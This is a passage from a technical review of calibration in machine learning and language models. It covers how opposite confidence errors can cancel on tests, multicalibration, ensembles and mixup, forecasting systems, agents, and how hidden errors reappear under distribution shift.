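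Noise can also look like cancellation. A perfectly calibrated model has some bins above the diagonal and some below it by chance. If its ECE on 1,000 questions were 3 points and its signed gap were near zero, it would appear to have 1.5 points of error in each direction. LifeEval largely avoids this problem because it compares confidence with life-table probabilities rather than single outcomes. For ordinary tests, Berta and colleagues estimate the error in each direction with the same held-out method they use for the total.

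A model with flat confidence can get a good calibration score with no visible error in either direction. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026), a forum post, asked six models to estimate the number of species in various groups of birds. GPT-4o had the best ECE, but only because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. The test had just 54 items per model, and the author calls it underpowered. GPT-4o's result is a case of calibration without discrimination. Opposite errors may have cancelled out, but the post doesn't show that GPT-4o was overconfident about some groups of birds and underconfident about others.

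### Multicalibration

Multicalibration turns the search for opposite errors into a requirement. Formally, for every listed group *G* and every confidence level *v*:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid \text{conf}=v,\;x\in G)=v$$

Checking each group's average confidence against its accuracy would be weaker, since errors could still cancel between confidence levels within the group.

The usual method for achieving multicalibration calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy for every combination of group and confidence level. It finds the combination where the squared gap multiplied by the combination's share of all answers is largest, and replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy. On the data used for fitting, this lowers the Brier score by exactly that product. Because groups can overlap, correcting one may change the gap in another, so the method repeats these steps until every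 remaining error is below a set tolerance.

The tolerance is looser for small groups. In the definition that Detommaso and colleagues use, the squared error allowed in a group is inversely proportional to its share of the questions. If the tolerance allows a typical error of 1 point over the whole test, it allows 10 points in a group that makes up 1% of the questions. A system can therefore meet the standard and still be badly miscalibrated on a small group.

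Someone also has to choose the groups. Detommaso and colleagues formed them by clustering prompts with similar text and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They warn that the method can fit noise when few answers share the same group and confidence level. One of their remedies is to correct all answers up to a given confidence level together, which gives each correction more data.

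Topics may not be the most useful groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether answers from Qwen3-8B were correct and multicalibrated it by topic. They then looked at computer-security answers to which it had assigned 70 to 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But the answers differed according to the model's written reasoning:

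| Computer-security answers at 70–80% confidence | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% | +25.6 points |
| Other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% | −14.2 points |
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% | +1.4 points |

These errors cancelled within one topic and one confidence bin, so neither measuring calibration by topic nor splitting the ECE by direction would have revealed them. Correcting the two groups separately would lower the Brier score on these answers by about 0.038, compared with 0.0002 for correcting them together. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so most groups probably show smaller differences.

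Their overall results on new answers are more modest. Compared with using topics alone, adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% on four question sets. Groups based only on the reasoning also improved calibration across topics. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can lower the Brier score only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups lack.

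### Sample size and false finds

Every slice contains fewer questions than the whole test, so its gap is less certain. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy on *n* questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*):

| Questions in the slice | Standard error | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
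| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A test of 1,000 questions gives a fairly precise overall figure, but if researchers split it into ten slices of 100, each slice has a standard error of 4 points. Suppose one slice has a true gap of +5 points and another has −5. The 10-point difference is less than twice its standard error of 5.7, so a test of this size would often fail to detect it. With 500 questions in each slice, the same difference would be about four standard errors.

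The opposite risk is finding differences that aren't there. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in all 57 MMLU subjects, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy in each, and the test has 100 questions per subject. Any given subject has only a 1.7% chance of showing a gap of 10 points or more between confidence and accuracy. Across 57 subjects, however, we should expect about one such gap, and there is a 62% chance of at least one. Some subjects will look overconfident and others underconfident, with an overall gap near zero, just as they would if real errors were cancelling out.

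The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when researchers check more slices. To keep the chance of any false find across the 57 subjects near 5%, a gap in a single subject would have to be about 13 points to count. With 1,000 questions per subject, a little over 4 points would be enough. If researchers also combine subjects with question length, format and difficulty, the number of possible slices grows quickly and the threshold rises further. A safer method is to pick out suspicious slices using one part of the data and measure them on another. A gap that came from luck will usually shrink toward zero on the new questions, while a real one should remain.

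Kobalczyk and van der Schaar follow this method and add a second check. For six of their 48 pairs, they shuffled the correct and incorrect labels in the data used for the search, reran the whole procedure 20 times, and used the real test data to measure the gaps in the slices it found. In three pairs, they found no gap with shuffled labels. In the other three, the average gaps were 2.5, 4.0 and 6.3 points, compared with 12.4, 8.3 and 13.5 for the real data.

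Gaps that remain on real test data are unlikely to be pure noise. Shuffling breaks the link between correctness and both confidence and question type, so the procedure could pick out answers with unusually high or low confidence, where the model may really be worse calibrated. Either way, the 13.5-point gap for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF should be compared with a baseline of 6.3 points, not zero.

Researchers can also test whether the gaps vary more across all the slices than chance would produce, rather than picking out the worst slice. Imam did this with 400 matching reading and topic questions in each of 26 languages. The largest Zuse model's signed gaps had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, and sampling noise alone would give about 1.4. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a real spread of about half a point, which can't be distinguished from zero. On the full test, where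 the mix of tasks differed between languages, one language had an ECE of 6.7 points. This was largely due to the tasks, since the Nordic languages had the grammar and quiz questions on which the model was badly calibrated.

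## Opposite errors within one answer

No calibration test can reveal two causes of error that cancel on the same answer, so researchers have to remove one cause and measure the other alone. This is easiest in a system that averages several forecasts, because researchers can score each forecast before averaging them.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

In the earlier example, two forecasters with separate clues each correctly said 75%, but their average was 15 points below the 90% that both clues together justify. Suppose instead that both overstate their clues and say 90%. Each is now overconfident by 15 points, but when they agree, their average of 90% is correct. When their clues conflict, one says 90% and the other 10%, and the average of 50% is also correct.

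| | Calibrated forecasters | Overconfident forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's confidence | 75% | 90% |
| Each forecaster's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average forecast when they agree | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 90% | 90% |

The overconfident pair's average is perfectly calibrated only because their clues are separate. If both forecasters had the same clue, they would always agree, and their average confidence would be 90%, but they would be right 75% of the time.

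Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a general formula for events with two outcomes. They measure overconfidence as the Brier score a forecaster actually gets, minus the score it would expect if its own probabilities were correct:

$$D(p)=E\bigl[(y-p)^2\bigr]-E\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *D* is positive for overconfidence, negative for underconfidence and zero for a calibrated forecaster, although errors on different questions can also cancel to give zero. For the average of *K* forecasts,

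$$D(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i D(p_i)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}E\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. It is never negative, so averaging lowers confidence by this measure unless the forecasts are identical. For the calibrated pair above, *D* goes from 0 to −0.047. For the overconfident pair, each forecaster has a *D* of 0.12 and the disagreement term is also 0.12, so the averaged forecast has a *D* of 0.

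Well before anyone applied the result to neural networks, statisticians knew that an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with pointing this out for yes-or-no events. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, warns that seeking diverse forecasters can therefore harm a combined probability forecast even if it improves the combined best guess.

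One way to avoid the problem is to transform the average afterwards, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) favours and the AIA Forecaster's correction does. Another is to multiply probabilities instead of averaging them. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) explains that multiplying raises confidence when several sources support the same answer, while averaging produces a compromise.

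### Averaged image classifiers

By 2020, many researchers believed that averaging neural networks improved calibration in general, and they had evidence that mixup improved it too. Mixup is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training examples to add variety. It blends two training pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% ship has a label in the same proportions. The network learns to give less extreme probabilities.

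Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They combined mixup, a form of data augmentation, with three ways of averaging predictions. With all three, mixup raised accuracy but made calibration worse. On CIFAR-100 they also compared a single network with an average of four, each trained with and without mixup. Only the versions trained with mixup were underconfident, and the average was more underconfident than the single network.

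An ordinary network is overconfident, so either mixup or averaging several networks can improve its calibration. Together they can overcorrect and make the predictions underconfident. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct label to the others, had a similar effect when combined with averaging. The effect was small on ImageNet, where mixup raised the ECE of an average of four networks only from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

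Wen and colleagues proposed applying mixup only to classes where the network was overconfident at that stage of training. In practice, this meant using it often for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, and rarely for cars and ships. They also tested the networks on pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. These are the ECEs, in percentage points, for averages of four networks that all used a further kind of augmentation, AugMix, which distorts pictures without changing their labels:

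| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, damaged | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixup | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| With mixup | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| With mixup for overconfident classes only | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

On CIFAR-100, mixup worsened calibration on clean pictures and improved it on damaged ones. Wen and colleagues explain that networks become more overconfident as pictures move further from the training data, so mixup's push toward underconfidence does no harm there. This is good evidence that two errors cancel, because calibration error on the damaged pictures grew when the researchers removed mixup. Mixup did not help on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, so the balance between the two errors depends on the data.

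Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem independently, mostly with very small training sets. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a single network had an ECE of 20.7 points. Mixup reduced this to 7.0, but averaging 30 networks trained with mixup raised it back up to 13.9. Averaging still improved the forecasts by other measures. In a related test, going from one network to 15 raised the ECE from 7.3 to 13.9 points but improved the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432.

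Their clearest test of averaging used the full CIFAR-100 training set and no mixup:

| System | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 points |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 points |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 points |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 points |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4 points |

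Correcting each network's overconfidence made the average much worse calibrated, because the overconfidence had been offsetting the effect of averaging. Averaging seems to have introduced some underconfidence. Someone who tested only the unscaled average would have seen a moderate error of 5.9 points and might have concluded that averaging had only removed some of the networks' overconfidence. The single networks' average confidence was at most 80.6% (their accuracy plus their ECE), and averaging cannot raise it. The unscaled average was therefore overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall, so at least part of its 5.9-point error must have been underconfidence.

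Averaging also affects calibration by raising accuracy, since the networks make different mistakes. The average of the scaled networks was 7.6 points more accurate than the individual networks, which accounts for more than half of its 13.2-point calibration error. Lower confidence accounts for most of the rest.

In another test, Rahaman and Thiery used one shared temperature for all the networks, chosen to produce the best score for the average of their predictions. At that temperature, the individual networks were slightly overconfident and the average was nearly calibrated. Tuning only the final output had created opposite errors inside the system. Rahaman and Thiery could see this because they had plotted both the individual networks and the average, but a developer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to suspect it.

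The two papers' results for damaged pictures conflict. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging networks trained with mixup on 1,000 pictures raised ECE from 6.6 to 15.1 points when the test pictures had added noise. The noise evidently did not cause enough overconfidence to offset the other two effects.

Later work supports the finding that mixup can cause underconfidence. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls rapidly as mixup gets stronger. According to *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), researchers have found that temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of networks trained with mixup, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

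Researchers agree less on whether to calibrate before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) recommends calibrating first, but its goal is an accurate combination of two models rather than a calibrated one. It also warns that averaging can work poorly if new conditions make one model more miscalibrated than the other.

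### A forecasting system built on GPT-4

It is harder to show that errors cancel in language models, because researchers usually cannot remove the suspected causes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which cancellation could have several causes. The system searched for news, summarised the articles and had two versions of GPT-4 estimate the chance of future events. The researchers found it "naturally well calibrated", and corrections such as isotonic regression did not improve it. The underlying models were not well calibrated when they answered without news or further training.

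One possible source of overconfidence was the fine-tuning data. Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 forecasts, each with written reasoning, and kept only those that scored better than the crowd on forecasting websites. That selection depends on the outcome, which no forecaster could have known. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives each of several events a 70% chance. When an event happens, only forecasts above 70% beat the crowd, and when it doesn't, only forecasts below 70% do. If the kept forecasts always differ from the crowd's by 20 points, the training target is 90% for the seven in ten events that happen and 50% for the three that don't. The average target is 78%, so a model that learns this average will be overconfident by 8 points.

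The researchers foresaw this, so they discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast to get the training targets. Each target was therefore within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast, which limits the overconfidence in the example to 3 points. Without the fine-tuned model, the system's Brier score was 0.186 instead of 0.179. The comparison covers Brier scores and accuracy but not calibration, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning caused any overconfidence.

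Averaging could have lowered the system's confidence. The system combined six forecasts, three from each of two versions of GPT-4, using a trimmed mean, which leaves out outlying values. But all six forecasts used the same article summaries, so some of their disagreement was probably random variation, which averaging can remove without making the final forecast underconfident.

Halawi and colleagues noticed that the system rarely gave low probabilities. They suspected hedging, which they attributed to GPT-4's safety training. As support, they report that on questions where the crowd's forecast was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse, presumably compared with the crowd.

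A forecaster can be right more often and still get a worse score if it is much less confident. For example, a crowd that is 97% confident and right 93% of the time has a Brier score of 0.067, while a system that is right every time but only 67% confident scores 0.109. But the 7-point improvement in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A calibrated crowd with at least 95% confidence should be right at least 95% of the time, which leaves room for an improvement of only about 5 points. The crowd must have been overconfident on these questions or unlucky, although it was well calibrated overall in the paper's results.

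Even if the figures are right, safety training is only one possible explanation. If one or two of the six forecasts were cautious, averaging would have pulled the final forecast away from 0 or 100%. Trimming reduces this effect but may not remove it. To rule out averaging as the cause, the researchers would have needed to score single forecasts on the same questions.

The system may also have lacked information that the crowd had, such as a decisive article that its search missed. When the crowd is nearly certain, the evidence is usually strong, so a calibrated but less informed system can look underconfident on those questions. It would then have to be overconfident on other questions to be calibrated overall, and the errors would cancel between questions, not within an answer.

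The same doubt applies to the paper's evidence on timing. On the validation questions used to develop it, the system did better than the crowd at early dates but worse as the questions neared resolution. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model kept hedging as the evidence became decisive. A search that missed late news would have the same effect.

Most of the system's remaining calibration error on the validation questions was underconfidence. Events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than forecast, and those with forecasts near 100% happened more often. Hedging or averaging could cause this, but missing information alone would not, because a poorly informed forecaster can still be calibrated. If fine-tuning did cause overconfidence, it was too weak to cancel the underconfidence at the extremes. The system's good overall calibration is just as consistent with little overconfidence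 and mild hedging as with two large errors that nearly cancelled.

### First answers and criticism

A more controlled experiment varied two influences on a model's confidence separately. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. The second prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer. It also included advice from a fictitious language model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100%. They tested the model on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

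They measured confidence in the first answer from token probabilities and compared it with what Bayes' rule would give. For example, suppose the model is 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The adviser's odds of being right are 7 to 3, so the model's odds should fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, a confidence of 63%. These are the average differences from the ideal, in percentage points:

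| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident by 21 points, and disagreement alone made it underconfident by 30. When both were present, the two biases partly cancelled and the average error was 8.6 points. Kumaran and colleagues could remove either bias by changing the prompt. They describe a potential "masking effect" of the first bias and subtract that bias before measuring the second. After this adjustment, the model still responded to disagreement twice as strongly as it should have, compared with 2.6 times as strongly when its answer was hidden.

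Adding the two biases measured separately, +21 and −30 points, would predict underconfidence of 9 points, but the model was overconfident by 8.6 points when both were present. Showing the first answer raised confidence by 21 points when there was no advice and by almost 39 when the adviser disagreed. One likely reason for the difference is that without opposing advice, confidence was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

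The biases also affected the model's decisions. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was shown. GPT-4o showed both biases too. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep its first answer when it was shown, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because its token probabilities were unavailable.

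The size of the cancellation is uncertain. The scores are signed averages, so larger opposite errors on different questions could have partly cancelled to give the 8.6 points. The ideal also starts from the model's own initial confidence, which still had an ECE of 9 points after temperature scaling, so a model could update perfectly by this standard and still be miscalibrated.

The experiment is nevertheless the most direct evidence here that opposite biases can offset each other in a language model's confidence. It does not show that either bias comes from post-training. The effect of showing the model its own answer resembles the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they placed answers in the assistant's turn. But excessive doubt after criticism differs from hedging on an ordinary question, where nobody has disagreed with the model.

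### Post-training overconfidence and hedging

The idea that post-training overconfidence and hedging cancel inside one language model is still a hypothesis. The main evidence for overconfidence comes from small models' token probabilities on factual questions, while that for hedging comes from averaged forecasts by o3 agents. These results don't establish that both errors occur in the same model, or that they affect the same number when they do.

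The two errors may also occur on different kinds of question, such as trivia and forecasts. Measuring calibration separately for each kind would then reveal them.

In the models where researchers have measured the effect of post-training most directly, the instruct versions were still badly overconfident, so any cancellation was far from complete. Near-complete cancellation is more plausible in a model such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose signed gap on LifeEval was −1.4 points. However, a model with neither error could have the same gap, and outside researchers can't distinguish the two cases without the base version, which they don't have.

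## When cancelled errors reappear

Errors that cancel on a test may stop cancelling when a system meets different questions. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The system has two errors of opposite sign.
2. The errors depend on different features of a question, or respond differently to the same feature.
3. The questions in use differ from the test questions in a way that changes one error more than the other.

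If all three are true, the errors no longer cancel, and some of the hidden error appears as overconfidence or underconfidence. This kind of difference between test and use is called a distribution shift.

There is good evidence that opposite errors occur on different questions, but nobody has shown that post-training overconfidence and hedging cancel on the same answer. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the kind of shift.

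### A different mix of questions

The maths and history system gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right on 65% of maths questions and 95% of history questions. If 90% of the questions in use are maths, its accuracy is 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 95% = 68%, and it is overconfident by 12 points. If 90% are history, its accuracy is 92%, and it is underconfident by 12 points. Its error on each subject is the same as before, and only the weights have changed. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of questions in slice *k* and *g<sub>k</sub>* is the signed gap there, the overall gap is

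$$\text{gap}=\sum_k w_k\,g_k$$

A test measures this sum for one weighting of subjects, and users' questions seldom match that weighting. Li and colleagues point out that someone using a language model is more likely to ask about one subject, such as abstract algebra, than about the full range of subjects in a benchmark.

If every *g<sub>k</sub>* is zero, no change in the weights can create a gap. Multicalibration therefore offers some protection against shifts in the mix. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves limits on the error after such a shift. The protection depends on whether the chosen groups can capture how much the frequency of each kind of question has changed. In the example, maths questions are 1.8 times as common as before and history questions 0.2 times as common, so grouping by subject is enough. If users instead ask harder maths questions than the test did,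 grouping by subject can't capture the change, and a system calibrated on each subject may still be miscalibrated.

This protection also assumes that the chance of being right on a given question stays the same. An election can make a model's answer about who is president wrong, even though the question and the model's confidence haven't changed. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such cases, but the groups must then depend on the outcomes as well as the questions. Developers rarely know in advance how the outcomes will change.

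### Harder and easier questions

In the odds example, a change in difficulty does no harm, because the two errors cancel at every true chance. This requires a very close match between them. Suppose that hedging instead subtracts a fixed 14 points from the overconfident figure:

| True chance | Overconfidence alone | After subtracting 14 points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36% | −14 points |
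| 60% | 69% | 55% | −5 points |
| 70% | 84% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 99% | 85% | −5 points |
| 95% | 99.7% | 86% | −9 points |

For true chances between 65% and 80%, the error never exceeds 1.5 points, so a test of medium difficulty would show almost no error. Harder and easier questions both reveal underconfidence, because squaring the odds has no effect at 50% and can raise confidence only slightly near 100%, while hedging still subtracts its full 14 points.

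A single fault can also make calibration depend on difficulty. In the line fitted earlier to the LifeEval results from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, confidence rises by only 0.56 points for each point of true chance. On that line, questions with an average true chance of 40% would show overconfidence of about 11 points. Poor calibration on harder questions therefore need not mean that two errors had cancelled.

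Sometimes a change to a question makes models less accurate even though they rate it as easier. *Wrong and More Confident* added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each of 60 economics problems. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models with reasoning ability lost about as much as those without it. Yet on average the models rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. The study didn't measure confidence, but if confidence follows these difficulty ratings, a model calibrated on the original problems would be overconfident by at least 12 points on the altered ones.

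### Wording and topic

If hedging has its own triggers, a shift could remove the hedging and leave the overconfidence. The system in the odds example would then report 94% for answers that are right 80% of the time. This is most likely if the triggers have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Hedging is somewhat related to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Some questions left out a necessary detail, so models had to guess what was meant, and 52.0% of the answers they gave to these questions were wrong. Models hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, but this difference could be due to chance. They hedged right answers to incomplete questions twice as often as right answers to complete ones (16.4% against 8.2%). Missing details therefore prompted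 some caution, but the added hedging did little to identify the wrong guesses.

Tone and subject may also affect how much a model hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, cites a 2025 finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A user's anxiety does not change whether an answer is right. This is only indirect evidence about hedging, because a model can leave out an explanation of a probability without lowering the probability itself.

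### Language

The most controlled evidence that a shift can affect accuracy and confidence unequally comes from Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a list. Other software uses these probabilities to choose a tool, for example, or to block a harmful request. The researchers compared English with 13 other languages using matched versions of the same questions. In English, average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points. These are the average changes in the other languages:

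| Type of question | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Knowledge | −6.5 points | −3.3 points |
| Inference and sentiment | −5.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Safety | −4.3 points | −1.3 points |
| All | −3.5 points | −1.8 points |

On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence fell equally, so the shift added no overconfidence. On the other types in the table, confidence fell at most half as much as accuracy. Suppose a developer accepts only answers above a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English. In Tamil, the same threshold gives 90% accuracy, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong doubles.

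These results do not show that errors had cancelled in English. The 0.4-point gap is an average over models whose gaps ranged from −6.4 to +5.7 points, so most of the cancelling was between models. A single fault, confidence that changes less than accuracy does, would also explain the change. Confidence fell by about half a point for each point of accuracy lost, which is close to the 0.56 from LifeEval.

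Fine-tuning can make calibration less sensitive to language. Before any training as a decision model, Google's Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English, but its accuracy was 2.8 points lower, so its overconfidence was 3.0 points higher. After Du and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples in all 13 languages, its overconfidence was only 1.1 points higher in other languages than in English.

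The way a test is translated can hide the problem. Overconfidence grew by 1.9 points on questions translated by people but did not grow on questions the researchers translated with a language model. This comparison mixes different tasks and languages, so the researchers also gave the models both translations of the same questions. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. A developer who uses a language model to translate an English test may therefore underestimate the shift.

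Readers can also introduce a shift. Terranova and colleagues showed hedging phrases to native speakers, and the suggested ranges had an average midpoint of 50% in English, 58% in Italian and 47% in Japanese. Hedging that sounds right to English readers could sound too confident in Italian. But GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so some of the difference may come from its choice of words.

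### Working as an agent

The confidence that AI agents report can change greatly over the many steps of a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Estimates made after the work was finished averaged 61 to 77%, but the agents had succeeded on only 22 to 35% of the tasks.

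Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27% of the tasks, gave these estimates:

| Stage of the task | Average confidence | Signed gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps done | 58% | +31 points | 0.62 |
| 50% of steps done | 37% | +10 points | 0.52 |
| 75% of steps done | 17% | −10 points | 0.52 |
| Finished | 61% | +34 points | 0.55 |

If average confidence fell steadily between the second and third estimates, it matched the success rate about five-eighths of the way through the task, then dropped below it. A test at the crossing point would have found no gap between the two, although the estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures. Confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 points on tasks that failed, so the growing doubt was not a response to signs of failure.

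General overconfidence and a growing doubt about unfinished work may have briefly cancelled out. But the estimates could also come from a single habit, such as judging a task by how complete the work looks. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but it does show that calibration at one stage of a task is weak evidence of calibration at another. Calibration also varied with information in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where agents overestimated their own scores on average, but the error shrank when they had more information.

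Panels of agents are a clearer case of opposite errors with different causes. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied panels of 20 agents that vote on an answer. The winning answer's share of the vote is the measure of confidence. If the wrong agents scatter their votes over many answers, that share can be small even when the winning answer is usually right, which makes the panel underconfident. But agents that see each other's answers can converge on the same mistake, and the panel is then overconfident.

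The researchers found that agents were underconfident when they independently answered GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The agents were overconfident on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, when they answered in a chain and could see earlier answers. Difficulty may explain part of this contrast. The paper's figures imply that agents working alone were right about 81% of the time on GSM8K and 22% on TruthfulQA. But the effect of communication also depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, 32% of the agents that had been right on their own were led to a wrong answer by the chain, compared with 6% on GSM8K. A panel whose errors balanced on one set of questions could therefore be badly calibrated on the other.

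### Culturally unfamiliar questions

Some of the largest calibration errors under unfamiliar conditions come from a test of local knowledge. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages about topics such as local history, customs and idioms. The models answered each question and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Among the models with reported figures, the ECE ranged from 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

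This is strong evidence of overconfidence, but not of errors that had previously cancelled. The study did not measure the same models' calibration on familiar questions with the same prompt, so they may have been overconfident there too. A model that always states 90% confidence would also be poorly calibrated on MSQA, even though it never hedged on familiar questions.

How the questions were chosen probably increased the measured overconfidence. Chen and colleagues encouraged the question writers to try their questions on commercial models, and flagged questions for review if three test models answered them correctly too often. This kind of selection can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If the writers drop half of the questions it got right, 40 of the remaining 60 answers are correct, so its accuracy falls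 to 67% and it appears overconfident by 13 points.

The size of the error is also uncertain for at least one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67.9% accurate in the main test and had an ECE of 39.1 points in the calibration test. At that accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 32.1 points, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. So either the model was less accurate in the calibration test, which used a different prompt, or it was underconfident at some confidence levels.

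### Corrections under shift

A correction can fail under shift if it relies on a relationship that changes. The AIA Forecaster's corrections helped less when the researchers fitted them on another benchmark. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a more serious failure. One version of its method had a low ECE on data similar to its fitting data, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when fitted on one set of maths problems and applied to another. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement had changed. Another version, which learned more of the correction from data, was more robust.

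Good calibration can also survive a shift in subject, even when the training covered only one. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The improvement in calibration carried over to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The paper treats SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, as a more extreme shift and interprets those results separately.

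### Whether the reasons matter

If a system's probabilities are right, how it arrives at them doesn't matter as long as conditions stay the same. A developer who keeps testing the system on current questions could reasonably rely on it.

A system without compensating errors can also fail when conditions change. It may have a single error that grows, or it may show no error on the test but be overconfident on subjects where it is less accurate. Failure under new conditions is therefore weak evidence that two errors had cancelled beforehand.

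Compensating errors add a risk because testing doesn't reveal them. If the system in the odds example were only overconfident, a test would show the 14-point gap and the developer could correct it. But the system also hedges, which cancels the overconfidence, so no gap appears until a shift removes one of the two errors.

A developer could also cause the change by training away the overconfidence but not the hedging. Similarly, Rahaman and Thiery made an average of image classifiers worse calibrated by correcting each classifier's calibration before averaging. Climate modellers have a similar concern about using a model tuned to past observations to project a warmer climate.

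How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden errors, which is unknown for current frontier models. If overconfidence and hedging each contribute only two points, losing one of them would expose a two-point error, which is smaller than the 2.7 points of overconfidence that switching from English to Tamil added to the decision models.

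## How climate modellers find compensating errors

Climate modellers adjust their models until the results resemble the observed climate, so a good match can come from errors that cancel. Unlike outside researchers who test a commercial AI system, they can change one process inside the model and run it again.

### Why climate models need tuning

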